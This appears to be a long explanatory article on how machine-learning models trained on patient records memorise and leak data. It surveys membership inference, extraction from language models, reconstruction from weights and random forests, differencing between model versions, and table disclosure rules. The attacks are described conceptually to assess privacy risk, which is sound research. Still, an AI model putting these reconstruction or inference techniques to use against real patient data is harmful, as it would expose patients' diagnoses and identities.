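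Cooper and Swanberg's team also compared older books with books by the same authors that were too new for Llama 3.1 70B to have seen. In the new book paired with *The Da Vinci Code*, the model gave no 50-token passage of the author's own prose a probability above about 10⁻²¹. If passages above that threshold count as memorised, the model had memorised 68.5% of the older book. But an attacker would have to prompt the model about 3 × 10²¹ times to see a passage with a probability of 10⁻²¹. With 100,000 attempts per passage, the attacker could get 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code* word for word. The team therefore calls a text extractable only if someone can obtain it with a realistic number of attempts.

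The larger figure also matters for a published model, because anyone with the weights can check whether a passage's probability is suspiciously high. Even passages the model would never print in practice are therefore open to membership inference.

Held-out text also partly overcomes another of Domingo-Ferrer's objections, that an attacker who reconstructs a record has no objective way to tell whether it is real. An attacker with similar records from elsewhere can measure the model's confidence on records outside its training data, as a baseline. Suitable books are easy to find, but few outsiders have comparable hospital letters.

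### What makes a model memorise

A model's size limits how much it can memorise. To measure the limit, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues trained small language models on random strings, which have no patterns to learn, so anything the models retained about them was memorised. The models stored about 3.6 bits per weight, regardless of how much data they were trained on. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports only about 0.8 bits per weight for one family of small models.

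Delphi-2M, the disease model trained on British volunteers, has 2.2 million weights, which could hold 7.9 million bits at 3.6 bits per weight. That is about 20 bits for each of its 402,799 training participants, enough for two undated diagnoses out of 1,000 possible ones. So the model cannot have memorised everyone's history. But it could store more about some people than others, and 7.9 million bits could hold eight undated diagnoses each for nearly 100,000 people.

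Larger models usually memorise more, but there are exceptions. Llama 3.1 70B had memorised less of *Sandman Slim* than the much smaller Pythia 12B, counting only passages that a model would reproduce with a probability of at least 50%. Newer Llama models had also memorised more of particular books than older ones of similar size, so training choices affect memorisation too.

Repetition in training makes text easier to extract. Phi 4, which was not trained on whole copyrighted books, could still continue passages from one such book, but these were quotations from the Bible and a Barack Obama speech that appear on many websites. Training for many passes also repeats each text, even if the dataset contains it only once. With very small datasets, Morris and Sitawarin's team could extract every training text from its first 32 tokens.

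Rarity also raises the risk, because a model can only fit a record as unusual as Vera's by memorising it. A rare record that appears repeatedly in the training data, such as one patient's details in fifty letters, is at risk for both reasons.

Stopping training early does not reliably prevent memorisation. According to the 2019 work on canaries, in a passage Domingo-Ferrer quotes, memorisation starts early in training and persists under common remedies for overfitting. He also cites later work in which carefully tuned versions of these remedies did better, but with a different measure of privacy.

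Removing duplicates from training data reduces extraction much more for large datasets than for small ones. Morris and Sitawarin's team removed all duplicates from a collection of web text, down to sequences of 64 tokens. As the dataset grew, the extraction rate fell until it was nearly the same for training text and held-out text, so the remaining successful extractions came from prediction rather than memorization. But membership inference was always easier than extraction, and in some cases it scored 0.97 out of 1 when the extraction rate was zero. Even if a hospital removes duplicate letters and then fails to extract any from its model, the model may still reveal who its patients are. Removing whole duplicate letters also leaves in place an address that appears in fifty different letters.

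### Solving for the records behind the weights

A classifier that outputs only a diagnosis does not output its training records, so attackers try to reconstruct them. The simplest method, model inversion, searches for the input that gives the highest score for a chosen diagnosis. *A Law of Data Reconstruction for Random Features (and Beyond)* (Iurada, Bombari and colleagues, 2025) states that this generally yields a typical example of the class instead of a particular training record. For lung cancer, it would produce an average lung cancer patient. But Vera is the only person with leukaemia in the twelve-patient register, so the typical leukaemia example might closely resemble her.

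A stronger method uses the way training works. Every training record pushes the weights in a direction that depends on its contents, called its gradient. Under simplifying assumptions, the whole change in the weights during training is a sum of these pushes:

final weights − starting weights = a₁g(x₁) + a₂g(x₂) + … + aₙg(xₙ)

Here x₁ to xₙ are the training records, g(x) is the gradient for record x, and a₁ to aₙ are multipliers. An attacker with the weights knows the left side and can calculate g for any record. The attacker then searches for records and multipliers that make the two sides equal. *Efficient Techniques for Data Reconstruction, with Finite-Width Recovery Guarantees* (Tansley, Makhlouf and colleagues, 2026) shows that several earlier attacks fit this form.

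The search can succeed only if the model has enough trained weights relative to the size of its training data. Each trained weight provides one equation, and each number in each training record is an unknown. Iurada and colleagues trained a simple network on 100 small photographs of 3,072 numbers each, which gives 307,200 unknowns. With more than 100 weights, the network could memorise the label of every photograph, but reconstructing the photographs became possible only above about 307,200 weights. At ten times that number, the team recovered all 100 photographs in recognisable form. They proved the main result only for a network in which training changes just the last layer, but the method also worked on deeper networks.

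By this count, Delphi-2M has only five or six equations per person, too few to determine a list of dated diagnoses. A model with the same 2.2 million weights, trained on 1,000 patients with 50 measurements each, would have 44 equations for every unknown. Tansley and colleagues also proved that an attacker needs fewer weights when each record is determined by fewer numbers than it contains. Medical measurements often have some of this structure, because many of them rise and fall together.

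Refael, Smorodinsky and colleagues (2025), in *No Prior, No Leakage*, dispute that training data can be reliably reconstructed from a model's weights. They studied a 2022 attack by Haim and colleagues on image classifiers and proved that, when the training data does not vary in every direction, infinitely many other datasets explain the same weights equally well. For example, one record can be replaced by two others, one on either side of it. Some of these datasets are arbitrarily far from the real one, and an attacker without prior knowledge cannot tell which is right. They also found in experiments that networks trained for longer were less vulnerable to this attack, whereas longer training makes models more vulnerable to extraction by prompting.

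The two results are compatible because Iurada's and Tansley's teams assume that all records, treated as points in space, lie at the same known distance from the origin. Three points on a straight line cannot all be at the same distance from it, so one record cannot be replaced by two on either side of it. Reconstruction therefore depends heavily on what the attacker already knows. An attacker knows a lot about patient records in advance, since birth years fall within a known range, sex has few recorded values and diagnoses come from a published list of codes. None of these studies tested whether this is enough to reconstruct a register, and their image experiments were far smaller than most hospital datasets.

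For language models, this kind of search fails because words are not numbers that a computer can adjust gradually. Morris, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights*, instead selected public web texts whose gradients together point from the original model's weights towards those of the fine-tuned one. In a test with a model that sorted news articles into four topics, a new model trained on the selected texts got 80% of articles right, compared with 65% for randomly selected texts and 88% for the real training data. The selected texts had a similar effect on training to the real data, but none of them came from it. Applied to a model fine-tuned on letters from an HIV clinic, the method might reveal that the letters were about HIV, but it would return other people's public texts and no patient's letter.

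## What attacks on models trained on patient records have found

A model trained on hospital records should also predict well for new patients, so a correct guess about a training patient is weak evidence that the model memorised that patient's record. As with memorised text, the relevant measure is how much better the model does on training patients than on comparable held-out patients.

Many of the studies use MIMIC-IV, a collection of de-identified records from a Boston teaching hospital that researchers can download after signing an agreement. Because outsiders can obtain the training data, they can check what a model has memorized from it.

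### Predicting a diagnosis or retrieving it

Tonekaboni, Fallahpour and colleagues (2025), in *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models*, proposed six tests for foundation models of health records, which are large models trained on many patients' histories and then adapted to different tasks. A history is a sequence of codes for diagnoses, medicines, laboratory results and the time between them. The team tried the tests on EHRMamba2, which was trained on MIMIC-IV.

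In the main test, they gave the model the start of a patient's record, without any codes directly related to a sensitive condition, and had it generate many continuations. They flagged the patient if the condition appeared in more than 30% of them. For mental health diagnoses, which about 6% of patients had, the results were:

| Information given to the model | AUC | Patients flagged | Share of flags that were correct |
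|---|---|---|---|
| Age only | 0.604 | 0 | none flagged |
| First 10 codes | 0.669 | 8 | 89% |
| First 20 codes | 0.681 | 11 | 73% |
| First 50 codes | 0.724 | 202 | 72% |

With 50 codes, a patient flagged by the test has a 72% chance of having a mental health diagnosis, up from 6% before the test, but the test finds only 11% of the patients who have one. The team reports no corresponding figures for held-out patients, so the table can't show whether the model recalled these diagnoses from its training data or inferred them.

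They therefore looked at individual flags. One patient's record contained a very low count of a type of immune cell, and the model predicted HIV, which is a reasonable inference. For a 48-year-old who had come to the emergency department with a history of falls, the model predicted alcohol abuse in 31% of the continuations. The team counted this as a failure because nothing in the record pointed clearly to alcohol. But heavy drinkers often fall, so the model may have inferred alcohol abuse from the falls.

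They changed the patient's age and left the rest of the record alone to test whether the model had memorised the patient's diagnosis or learned a general pattern. If a small change in age makes the model stop predicting the diagnosis, the model has probably tied it to one person. In the two cases they describe in detail, hepatitis C and alcohol abuse, the predictions stayed similar for patients of similar ages, which suggests a general pattern. The test can miss memorisation if the model has tied a diagnosis to an unusual sequence of codes, because changing the age may then make no difference.

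The other tests found little. The records the model reproduced most closely were short and full of routine laboratory tests, mostly with normal results. A membership inference attack on 10,000 records gave training patients slightly higher scores, but the difference was not statistically significant. The team also entered codes that occur only once in the training data, to see whether patients with rare conditions are more exposed. Two of these codes led to sensitive predictions, but the codes themselves stood for dependence on sedatives and a mild manic episode, so anyone who had the code already had the sensitive information.

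### An audit of 228,508 patients

Stibbe, Placidi and colleagues (2026), in *Constructing and Validating Memorisation Audits for EHR Foundation Models*, included held-out patients in every test. They trained a model with 49.5 million weights on the MIMIC-IV histories of 228,508 patients. They tested three versions of it, saved early in training, when it best predicted held-out records, and at the end of training.

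In the first test, of reconstruction, the team gave the model up to 400 tokens of a record and compared the next 100 tokens it generated with the real ones, for 3,000 training patients and 3,000 held-out patients. Longer excerpts improved the results for both groups. Results were better for training patients by only 0.6 to 0.7 percentage points, and only in the two later versions with at least 320 tokens of context.

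The second test concerned depression. For each patient, the team entered just enough of the start of the record to distinguish it from every other record in the training data. The model then generated 20 continuations of up to 1,000 tokens each. For the version that predicted best, depression appeared in these shares of the continuations:

| | Training patients | Held-out patients |
|---|---|---|
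| 300 patients with a depression diagnosis | 16.4% | 16.8% |
| 300 patients without one | 11.0% | 12.0% |

The model's output included depression more often for patients who had it, so even these short excerpts contain some clues. This was equally true of held-out patients, so being in the training data did not raise the rate. Without the right-hand column, the 16.4% could have been mistaken for a leak.

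The test could still have missed a few exposed patients. If the model had fully memorised the diagnoses of three of the 300 training patients tested, the average would have risen by less than one percentage point, within the margin of error. Three in 300 is one per cent, which across the whole training set would be almost 2,300 people. The attack was also deliberately weak. Its prompts were short, and in about a third of the patients with depression the diagnosis first appears more than 1,000 tokens into the record. An attacker who knew more of the record might have done better.

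For the third test, the team trained a second model on the same patients and ended each history with a canary, a randomly chosen label of A or B. Clinical patterns cannot predict a random label, so a model that guesses it better than chance must have memorised something about the patients. The AUC for recovering training patients' labels rose from 0.512 early in training to 0.549 in the best-predicting version, while for held-out patients it stayed at about 0.5.

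This is a very weak signal for any one person. The model gave the correct label a probability above 55% for 30,529 training patients and the wrong label a probability above 55% for 22,311. An attacker who considered only these patients would be right 58% of the time. The model gave a label a probability above 75% for only two patients, and one of those labels was wrong. The model had enough capacity to store the labels, because at the 3.6 bits per weight that Morris and colleagues measured, it could hold about 780 bits per patient, and a label takes one bit.

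The team then checked that the test could detect memorisation by training a model for too long on only 1,000 patients. That model gave the correct label a probability above 75% for 979 of them. The AUC was 1.000 for these patients but still 0.5 for held-out patients. Since the team changed both the number of patients and the degree of overfitting, the comparison does not show which mattered more. They also tested no sizes in between, although many disease registers have more than 1,000 patients but far fewer than 228,508.

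Strictly, the canary result applies only to the model trained with canaries, though the model trained without them predicted about equally well. Models may also memorise real diagnoses more easily than canaries, because each canary appears once, at the end of a history, while a chronic disease may be recorded at every visit.

### Language models trained on clinical notes

Research on clinical text began with smaller models. In 2021, Lehman and colleagues tried to recover patients' details from a version of the language model BERT trained on clinical notes. According to Tonekaboni's team, simple prompts failed, but Lehman and colleagues warned that more advanced attacks might work. Also in 2021, Jagannatha and colleagues measured membership leakage of up to 7% in some clinical language models and found that smaller models leaked less.

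Larger models that write text can reproduce much more. Li, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine*, which *Nature Communications* published in June 2026, fine-tuned two models with 8 billion weights on the records of 10,000 inpatients in the Yale New Haven hospital system. The task was to list a patient's diagnoses. The records still contained names and dates, because the team wanted to see what the models would retain. They then entered the beginning of each training record and counted how often a model continued it with at least 30 consecutive tokens from the original. For the general-purpose model Llama 3, the shares were:

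| Length of the excerpt entered | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 50 tokens | 0.00% | 2.29% |
| 100 tokens | 0.08% | 3.89% |
| 200 tokens | 0.69% | 17.26% |
| 500 tokens | 7.24% | 28.17% |

Across 10,000 outputs, the fine-tuned model reproduced 3,192 identifiers that the team confirmed in the patients' own records: 2,212 dates and ages, 901 names and 79 locations. This happened even though the team used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that takes less compute and that greatly reduced membership inference in the experiments with GPT-2.

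The control is weak because Li's team compared each model only with itself before fine-tuning. That comparison shows that fine-tuning caused the increase, but not how much of the increase concerns individual patients. Fine-tuning also teaches a model the hospitals' stock phrases, so it would probably match 30 tokens in some notes that it was never trained on. Even the original Llama 3 did so for 7.24% of the records when given 500 tokens. Some of the names may belong to doctors who sign many patients' reports, as in the team's invented example. The team measured accuracy on 3,000 more patients from the same hospitals, and running the same test on them would have shown how much of the increase was specific to the patients in the training data.

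Still, the outputs can't consist only of stock phrases. The team read 200 outputs that overlapped noticeably with the original notes and found 98 sensitive details other than standard identifiers, including 19 references to substance abuse or similar problems. They also found 30 identifiers that the automatic detection software had missed. A hospital that de-identified its notes with such software before training would leave both kinds of information in them.

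As in the 2019 work on canaries, memorisation began before the models were overfitted. In the medical version of Llama 3, it rose markedly by the third or fourth pass through the data, while the model's diagnostic accuracy was still improving. Accuracy peaked at the seventh pass, when the model reproduced 7.53% of the records from 100-token excerpts. By the tenth pass, it reproduced 11.61%.

Membership inference on a similar kind of model has produced much weaker results. Nemecek, Yun and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Membership Inference Vulnerabilities in Clinical Large Language Models*, attacked Llemr, a model fine-tuned to answer questions about MIMIC-IV patients. They used 10,000 question-and-answer pairs from its training data and 10,000 held-out pairs. A loss-based attack had an AUC of 0.539 and found 1.46% of the training pairs at a 1% false positive rate. Rewording the questions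 and answers made almost no difference, so an attacker would not need the exact text.

These attacks were simple. The team trained no reference models, although such models made a large difference in the experiments with photographs. They also scored each question separately, whereas an attacker interested in one patient could combine the scores for many questions about her.

However, even an AUC of 0.54 may not come from memorisation. In *Osler*, Balachandran (2026) tested two medical models for leaks before releasing their weights. The models choose between possible answers, such as billing codes. About a third of their training examples came from MIMIC-IV patients admitted before 2014, and the held-out examples came from later admissions. The base models had never been trained on these records, but the attack still reached an AUC of 0.54 on them, because the wording of notes and the mix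 of patients had changed over time. After training, the AUC was 0.588 for the larger Osler model and 0.564 for the smaller one. Only the increases, 0.047 and 0.025, can count as memorisation. Nemecek's team reported no such baseline for Llemr.

Balachandran had decided in advance to release the models only if the increase was at most 0.05. The larger one passed, but its margin of error runs from 0.032 to 0.063, so the true increase could be above the limit. Training had covered only about 15% of the planned data, and Balachandran correctly tested examples that both models had been trained on. An earlier set that included unused examples gave an AUC of about 0.50, which would have made the models look perfectly safe.

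Balachandran also gave the smaller model the first 128 tokens of each of 300 discharge notes, and it reproduced none of the notes. The longest match was one token. Hospital notes are full of standard phrases, so even a model that had memorised nothing should sometimes get several tokens in a row right. The result suggests that this model, which was built to choose answers, barely writes clinical text. If so, the test is weak evidence about what the weights contain. The larger model has no component for writing text, but someone with the weights could try to train one.

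### Heart recordings from small cohorts

Attacks have had the highest success rates on models trained on ECGs, which are recordings of the heart's electrical activity. Wang, Khatibi and colleagues (2026), in *Membership Inference Attacks Expose Participation Privacy in ECG Foundation Encoders*, tested four types of encoder, training each separately on five public datasets. An encoder turns a recording into a list of numbers for use in other tasks. In one attack, the attacker has the encoder's output for some known training patients and checks whether a new person's output is close to theirs.

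For two of the four encoders, this attack had an AUC of 1.000 on two small datasets, one of them of heart failure patients. On the largest dataset, of patients with high blood pressure, the AUCs for these encoders were 0.69 and 0.68. The team concluded that small cohorts and those from a single institution leak the most.

The control group makes this conclusion uncertain. Nearly everyone in each dataset had gone into training, so the team took its non-members from the other datasets. In the heart failure test, the members had heart failure and most of the non-members probably did not, so an attack could succeed by recognising the disease. It could also succeed by recognising the equipment, because the original recordings ranged from 128 to 1,000 measurements per second. Wang's team acknowledge this and argue that identifying the institution behind a recording is itself a privacy risk. That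 is true, but a program could identify the institution without access to the model.

The groups also seem to have been tiny. Many reported detection rates, such as 0.333, 0.833 and 0.571, are simple fractions, which suggests that the team tested only six or seven members in some cases. Nobody can verify a false positive rate of 1% with so few people. The 1,000-patient model from Stibbe's team is better evidence that small cohorts are at risk, because its held-out patients came from the same hospital.

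### Copies of patients' scans

Memorisation is easier to tell from prediction in medical images, because a model may correctly guess that a patient has depression but can't guess the exact shape of someone's organs. Some hospitals hope to share artificial scans in place of real ones. *Unconditional latent diffusion models memorize patient imaging data* (Dar, Seyfarth and colleagues, 2025) examined latent diffusion models, which produce such scans by starting from random noise and removing it step by step, and found that they sometimes generated copies of real patients' scans.

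These models produced better images than two older types, autoencoders and generative adversarial networks, but memorised more. Training for too long increased memorisation, while smaller models, larger datasets and random alterations to the training images reduced it. Anyone who has another scan of the same patient may be able to recognise a memorised copy, even with no name attached.

### Patients with several records

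Knolle, Menten and colleagues (2026), in *Memorisation bias in medical AI*, ruled out ordinary clinical prediction by comparing models trained with and without a patient, as LiRA does. They used ECGs, chest X-rays and emergency department records, and trained 200 models for each dataset. About half of the models were trained on any given patient's data. To check the method, they also compared randomly split groups of models, and found no significant differences for any record.

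Their test covered the records used in training and also later records of the same patients, which no model had seen. In the emergency department data, the share of records with a detectable change in prediction depended heavily on the type of model:

| Type of model | Training records affected | Later records affected |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 93.53% | 2.25% |
| Neural network | 3.61% | 0.12% |
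| Logistic regression | 0.77% | 0.04% |

A random forest averages the predictions of many decision trees, each of which sorts patients into ever smaller groups. Random forests, which hospitals often use for tables of patient data, memorised far more than the neural network. Logistic regression memorised least, which fits disclosure experts' view that ordinary regressions are safe to release.

Most of the changes were small, and an attacker with one published model could not detect a difference that only shows up when comparing 200 models. But in the models trained on ECGs or X-rays, the predicted probability for some later records changed by more than 70 percentage points depending on whether the patient's earlier records had been in the training data. Predictions changed even for some ECGs taken more than 25 years after the patient's last training record. An attacker may therefore not need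 the record used in training, since a newer one from the same patient can carry part of the signal.

Training a model on patients' records can also harm those patients without any attack. When patients came back with a new disease, models trained on their earlier records missed it more often than models trained without those records. The number of extra missed diagnoses in the simulation was modest.

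Clinical notes have a similar problem, because doctors often copy text from one note to the next with small changes. In *The mosaic memory of large language models*, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026) found that a slightly altered copy of a text can contribute up to 0.8 times as much to memorisation as an exact copy, and that the usual methods of removing duplicates leave such near-copies in place. They studied general language models, not clinical ones.

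An earlier *Nature* study by Knolle's team found that membership inference succeeds almost perfectly for some patients, and that groups with few patients in the training data bear a disproportionate share of the risk.

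## Which table and record rules carry over to models

A decision tree resembles a published table more than any other model. It sorts patients into groups, called leaves, by a series of yes-or-no questions, and its prediction for each leaf is the most common diagnosis there. Preen and Smith (2025) note in *A Hierarchical Approach for Assessing the Vulnerability of Tree-Based Classification Models* that a tree divides patients in exactly the way a table does, so a checker can count the people behind each leaf. If the minimum cell count carries over to any model, it should carry over to a decision tree.

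### A leaf as a table cell

By default, the free software library scikit-learn, which many researchers use to build trees, lets a leaf contain a single patient. Smith, Preen and colleagues (2022), in *Safe machine learning model release from Trusted Research Environments*, call this default risky. On the twelve-patient register, the software first separates patients born in 1952 or earlier from the rest. It then splits the younger group by district, and splits those from South by birth year again. The leaf for patients from South born in 1975 or later contains only Vera, who has leukaemia.

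The boundary between the last two leaves can also reveal Vera's birth year. The software places it midway between the birth years of the two nearest patients, 1958 and 1991, so the file records it as 1974.5. Anyone who knows that the older patient was born in 1958 can calculate that Vera was born in 1991.

An agency can rule out such leaves by setting a minimum leaf size. The idea is not new: *Simultaneous Discrimination Prevention and Privacy Protection in Data Publishing and Mining* (2013) describes an earlier method that builds a k-anonymous tree directly from private records. An example rule in DARE UK's *Recommendations for disclosure control of trained Machine Learning (ML) models* (2022), guidance from a British programme on research with sensitive data, sets the minimum at five. With only twelve patients, a minimum of three is more practical, and it produces a tree with four leaves:

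| Leaf (birth year) | Lung | Breast | Bowel | Leukaemia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1948 or earlier | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1949–1952 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1953–1957 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 1958 or later | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Scikit-learn saves these counts with the model, so anyone with the file can read them. Every leaf has three patients, but the file contains counts of one and two, which an agency would hide in a table. A minimum leaf size therefore works more like k-anonymity than like a cell threshold, because it controls the size of a group but not what its members have in common. The three oldest patients all have lung cancer, so a neighbour who knows Otto's age and that he is in the register learns his diagnosis.

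Preen and Smith propose a check for this kind of class disclosure. They count a model as risky if it gives any diagnosis a probability below k divided by the number of training records. With k = 10 and 10,000 patients, the limit is 0.1%. A leaf that gives any diagnosis zero probability always fails. But a model that has correctly learned that women don't get prostate cancer fails too, so a checker has to separate structural zeros, which reflect impossible combinations, from zeros that reveal something about the patients.

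An agency can repair a single tree much as it would repair a table, by merging leaves or by deleting the counts and keeping only the most common diagnosis in each leaf. With the counts deleted, the two oldest groups would both have the label "lung cancer", and a reader could not tell which one was unanimous. A minimum count protects a single tree about as well as it protects a table, and it has the same gaps.

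### Combining the trees of a forest

Random forest software usually gives each tree a different random selection of attributes. Suppose the second tree in a forest uses only sex and district. With a minimum leaf size of three, its leaves are the four rows of the register's table of counts, with three patients each. The first tree places the one leukaemia patient among those born in 1958 or later, and the second places her among the women from South. A reader who combines the trees learns that this patient is a woman from South born in 1958 or later, which is a smaller group than any leaf in either tree describes.

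Ferry, Fukasawa and colleagues automated this kind of reasoning in *Trained Random Forests Completely Reveal your Dataset* (2024). They treated every patient's attributes as unknowns and every count as a constraint, and had a solver search for records that fit all the trees. The problem is NP-hard, which means nobody knows a fast method for every large case, but existing solvers solved realistic ones. When every tree used all the records, the attack recovered the training data completely or almost completely, even from a few trees. By default, most software gives each tree a random draw of the records, in which some patients appear several times and others not at all. Even then, the attack recovered most of the data.

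The attack needs the counts, so deleting them from the file would stop this form of it but would make predictions less precise. Adding noise to the counts is less reliable. *Training Set Reconstruction from Differentially Private Forests* (2025) reports that every forest that had noisy counts and still made useful predictions remained vulnerable to reconstruction.

Preen and Smith found signs of the same problem with membership inference. They trained trees and forests with thousands of combinations of settings on six mostly medical datasets and attacked each model with LiRA, the likelihood ratio attack. They derived simple rules for predicting which settings would be among the riskiest fifth. For single trees, every rule requires a minimum leaf size below 20. For forests, one rule does not depend on leaf size. It classes a forest as risky if it has 50 or more trees, allows at least five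 levels of questions and considers only some attributes at each split. This held for every leaf size they tested, up to 20.

According to DARE UK's guidance, a forest can be unsafe even if each of its trees is safe. A minimum leaf size is still worth setting, since avoiding risky settings reduces performance little. On one of Preen and Smith's datasets, it lowered the best forest's AUC by 0.005 and the attack's by 0.13. But it doesn't guarantee that a forest is safe, because the number of patients in one leaf no longer limits what a reader can learn from all the leaves together.

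### Examples per class in a neural network

Neural networks have no leaves, so Preen and Smith suggest counting how many other training patients get the same answer as a given patient, to some number of decimal places. This is weaker than a cell count, because a model can give a patient the same answer as a hundred others even if it reached that answer by memorising the patient's record.

Another substitute is the number of training patients with each diagnosis. Tobaben, Ito and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of Dataset Properties on Membership Inference Vulnerability of Deep Transfer Learning*, measured how this number affects membership inference. They took a large image model pre-trained on general pictures, trained a new final layer on smaller datasets, including one of tissue samples in two classes, and attacked the resulting models with LiRA.

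The attacker's advantage, which is the true positive rate minus the false positive rate, fell steadily as the number of examples per class grew. It followed a power law:

log(advantage) = −β × log(examples per class) + constant

At higher false positive rates β was about 0.5, so four times as many examples halved the advantage. The team derived the same value from a simplified classifier that stores only the average of each class. In a class of S patients, one patient shifts the average in proportion to 1/S, while chance differences in the other patients shift it in proportion to 1/√S. The ratio of the first shift to the second is proportional to 1/√S, which shrinks as the class grows but never reaches zero, so one patient's effect never disappears completely.

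For the single most exposed record, β was only 0.27, so halving the advantage against that person takes about 13 times as many examples. The team also estimated how many examples per class a two-class model would need before LiRA did no better than differential privacy allows at each of four strict levels, from ε = 0.25 to ε = 1. An attack can flag members at most about 2.7 times as often as non-members at ε = 1, the loosest level, and about 1.3 times as often at ε = 0.25, the strictest. The table gives the estimates for these two levels.

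| Limit on flagging members | Average record, 10% false positives | Average record, 0.1% false positives | Most exposed record, 10% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.7 times as often | 160 | 19,000 | 7 million |
| 1.3 times as often | 5,400 | 320,000 | 5.5 billion |

The figures in the last column extrapolate far beyond any dataset the team used, so only their order of magnitude matters. In a country of six million people, a disease that affects one person in 2,000 has about 3,000 patients. That would be enough to meet the looser limit for the average patient at a false positive rate of 10%, but not at 0.1%, where an attacker's flags are most reliable. The most exposed patient would remain exposed even if all six million people had the disease.

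More patients per diagnosis is better, but no count is equivalent to the minimum of ten in a table cell. Two further results make such a threshold harder to set. More classes tended to make a model more vulnerable, and a register can have hundreds of diagnoses. Models that other researchers had trained from scratch were also more vulnerable than the power law predicted, and Tobaben and colleagues caution that it may not hold for large networks trained this way. FCAI's *How can we ensure anonymity of AI systems?*, a summary from the Finnish research centre involved, concludes that developers would need impractically large datasets to remove the vulnerability effectively.

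### Counting weights against records

For regressions, checkers usually require at least ten more records than coefficients. For other models, Preen and Smith also subtract the number of parameters from the number of records, counting the trainable weights of a neural network or the values that define the branches of a forest. Delphi-2M, the disease model trained on British volunteers, has between five and six weights per person, and the hospital model that Stibbe's team audited has more than 200 per patient. Applied strictly, the rule would block nearly every neural network, including these two, even though tests found little memorisation in them on average.

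Passing the check is not much evidence of safety either. The two-class image classifiers in the Helsinki and Kyoto study have only about 1,500 trainable weights, so one trained on 20,000 examples per class passes by more than 38,000 records. But the team estimates that protecting its most exposed record would take millions of examples per class. The same can happen in an ordinary linear regression on 1,000 patients. If it includes a yes-or-no variable that is "yes" only for one patient, Vera, that variable's coefficient makes the formula fit her outcome exactly. The surplus of records over coefficients describes the dataset as a whole, so it can be large even when one coefficient depends on one person.

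The comparison is more useful against reconstruction of the whole dataset, but there the number of weights per recorded value matters, not the number per patient. DARE UK recommends a cruder version of the check, which compares file sizes. A model file should be far smaller than its training data, except for some large neural networks. This check catches models that include their training data by mistake, since some functions, such as `glm()` in the statistics language R, save the data inside the model by default.

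Preen and Smith tested how well checks of this kind predict vulnerability to membership inference. They combined the degrees of freedom, the smallest group size and class disclosure into one warning and compared it with the results of LiRA on about 73,600 combinations of dataset, model type and settings. Almost every model with a warning was vulnerable to some degree, but so were many without one. In 90% of models with a warning and more than 55% of those without, the share of actual members differed significantly between the few records LiRA rated most likely to be members and the few it rated least likely. At low false positive rates, however, only a few hundred models gave results that chance could not explain, so the attack was often weak whether or not a model had a warning.

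An agency can therefore use the warning to reject models, but not to approve them. The same applies to overfitting, which the degrees-of-freedom rule helps prevent in regressions. Attacks get weaker when a model performs as well on new data as on its training data, as Jebreel and colleagues say, but *Membership Inference Attacks Beyond Overfitting* (2025) notes that such models can still leak a small part of their training data.

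### Models that store their training records

A nearest-neighbour classifier contains all its training records, and a support vector machine contains those closest to the boundary between classes. Gaussian processes also contain training records, because they predict by comparing new cases with old ones. Publishing any of these models therefore discloses patient records if it was trained on them, which no agency would knowingly do in a table.

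DARE UK's guidance describes a demonstration with a public hospital dataset, in which researchers wanted to take a support vector machine that predicts patients' survival out of a secure environment. The model was accurate, but staff found that it contained exact copies of 441 of the 798 patient records. Staff asked for the records to be removed, but the researchers said the model would not work without them. The remaining options were to train a different kind of model or to keep this one on a secure server and let hospitals send it queries.

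The ban on raw records carries over to models almost unchanged, because a checker can look for copies of records in the model file. But the ban covers only literal copies. A neural network contains no rows, so it passes even if someone could extract a patient's letter from it word for word.

### Removing the most exposed records

When a record stands out in a file, the agency can blank out some of its values or delete it. For a model, the developer would test which training records are most exposed, remove them and train again. Carlini, Papernot and colleagues tried this with 50,000 small photographs in *The Privacy Onion Effect* (2022). They ran LiRA on 200,000 models to find the 5,000 most exposed photographs and trained new models on the other 45,000.

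At a false positive rate of 0.01%, the attack had found 1.5% of all the photographs but only 0.1% of the 45,000 that the team kept. The team expected about the same rate for those 45,000 in the new models, but it rose to 0.6%. Removing the most exposed photographs had exposed others. Removing 100 at a time and testing again after each round made almost no difference to the result.

The team ruled out several explanations, including the smaller dataset and the models having more room to memorise. The effect seems to occur because unusual records partly hide each other. For ten photographs that had become much more exposed, removing all 5,000 had raised the attacker's advantage from 0.42 to 0.80 on average, on a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is certainty. Removing only the 25 most influential photographs for each of the ten raised it to 0.64. In a support vector machine, for example, if a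 developer deletes the stored records nearest the boundary, the next nearest take their place.

Tables have a similar problem, since hiding one cell can force the agency to hide a second. But software can calculate which second cell to hide, because all the sums are known. With a model, the developer can find out who has become exposed only by retraining it and attacking it. Removing patients' records is also a particular problem in medicine, because the most exposed patients are often those with rare diseases, and a model trained without them can't recognise those diseases.

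Giving exposed records less weight and adding noise during training may work better than removing them. Brännvall and colleagues cite a test of this approach on one benchmark, where the risk fell for both exposed and ordinary records, with no visible shift of risk to other records.

### Rounding the answers

The English hospital rule protects Otto in the twelve-patient register because the rounded counts are the same with and without him. A query service can also round a model's answers, for example to the nearest ten per cent, or return only the most likely diagnosis. This reduces the risk of membership inference but does not remove it.

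Rounding a model's output probabilities gives no protection if the provider publishes the weights, because recipients can run the model and read the exact probabilities. They can also remove any software that rounds the probabilities before display.

Rounding a model's weights can disrupt the strongest membership attacks only if it also disrupts the model's predictions, because those attacks use only the probability that the model gives to a person's true outcome. Rounding does much less harm to a table, because most readers don't mind whether a hospital had 213 patients or 215.

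### Comparing versions of a model

Differencing works on models at least as well as on tables. Suppose a hospital publishes a classifier that stores the average of each of 50 measurements over 1,000 heart failure patients. One patient withdraws, and the hospital publishes a new version based on the other 999. Multiplying each original average by 1,000 and subtracting 999 times the new one gives that patient's measurements. Both versions easily meet a minimum-count rule, and neither contains a raw record.

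A neural network does not allow such an exact subtraction, because training starts from random weights and any two versions differ slightly throughout, but an attacker can still compare their answers. If one version gives Vera a 95% probability of leukaemia and the next gives her 12%, the hospital probably removed her record in between. The second version then serves as the reference model that the attacker would otherwise have to train. For Karl, whose lung cancer is typical, the two versions would give nearly the same answer.

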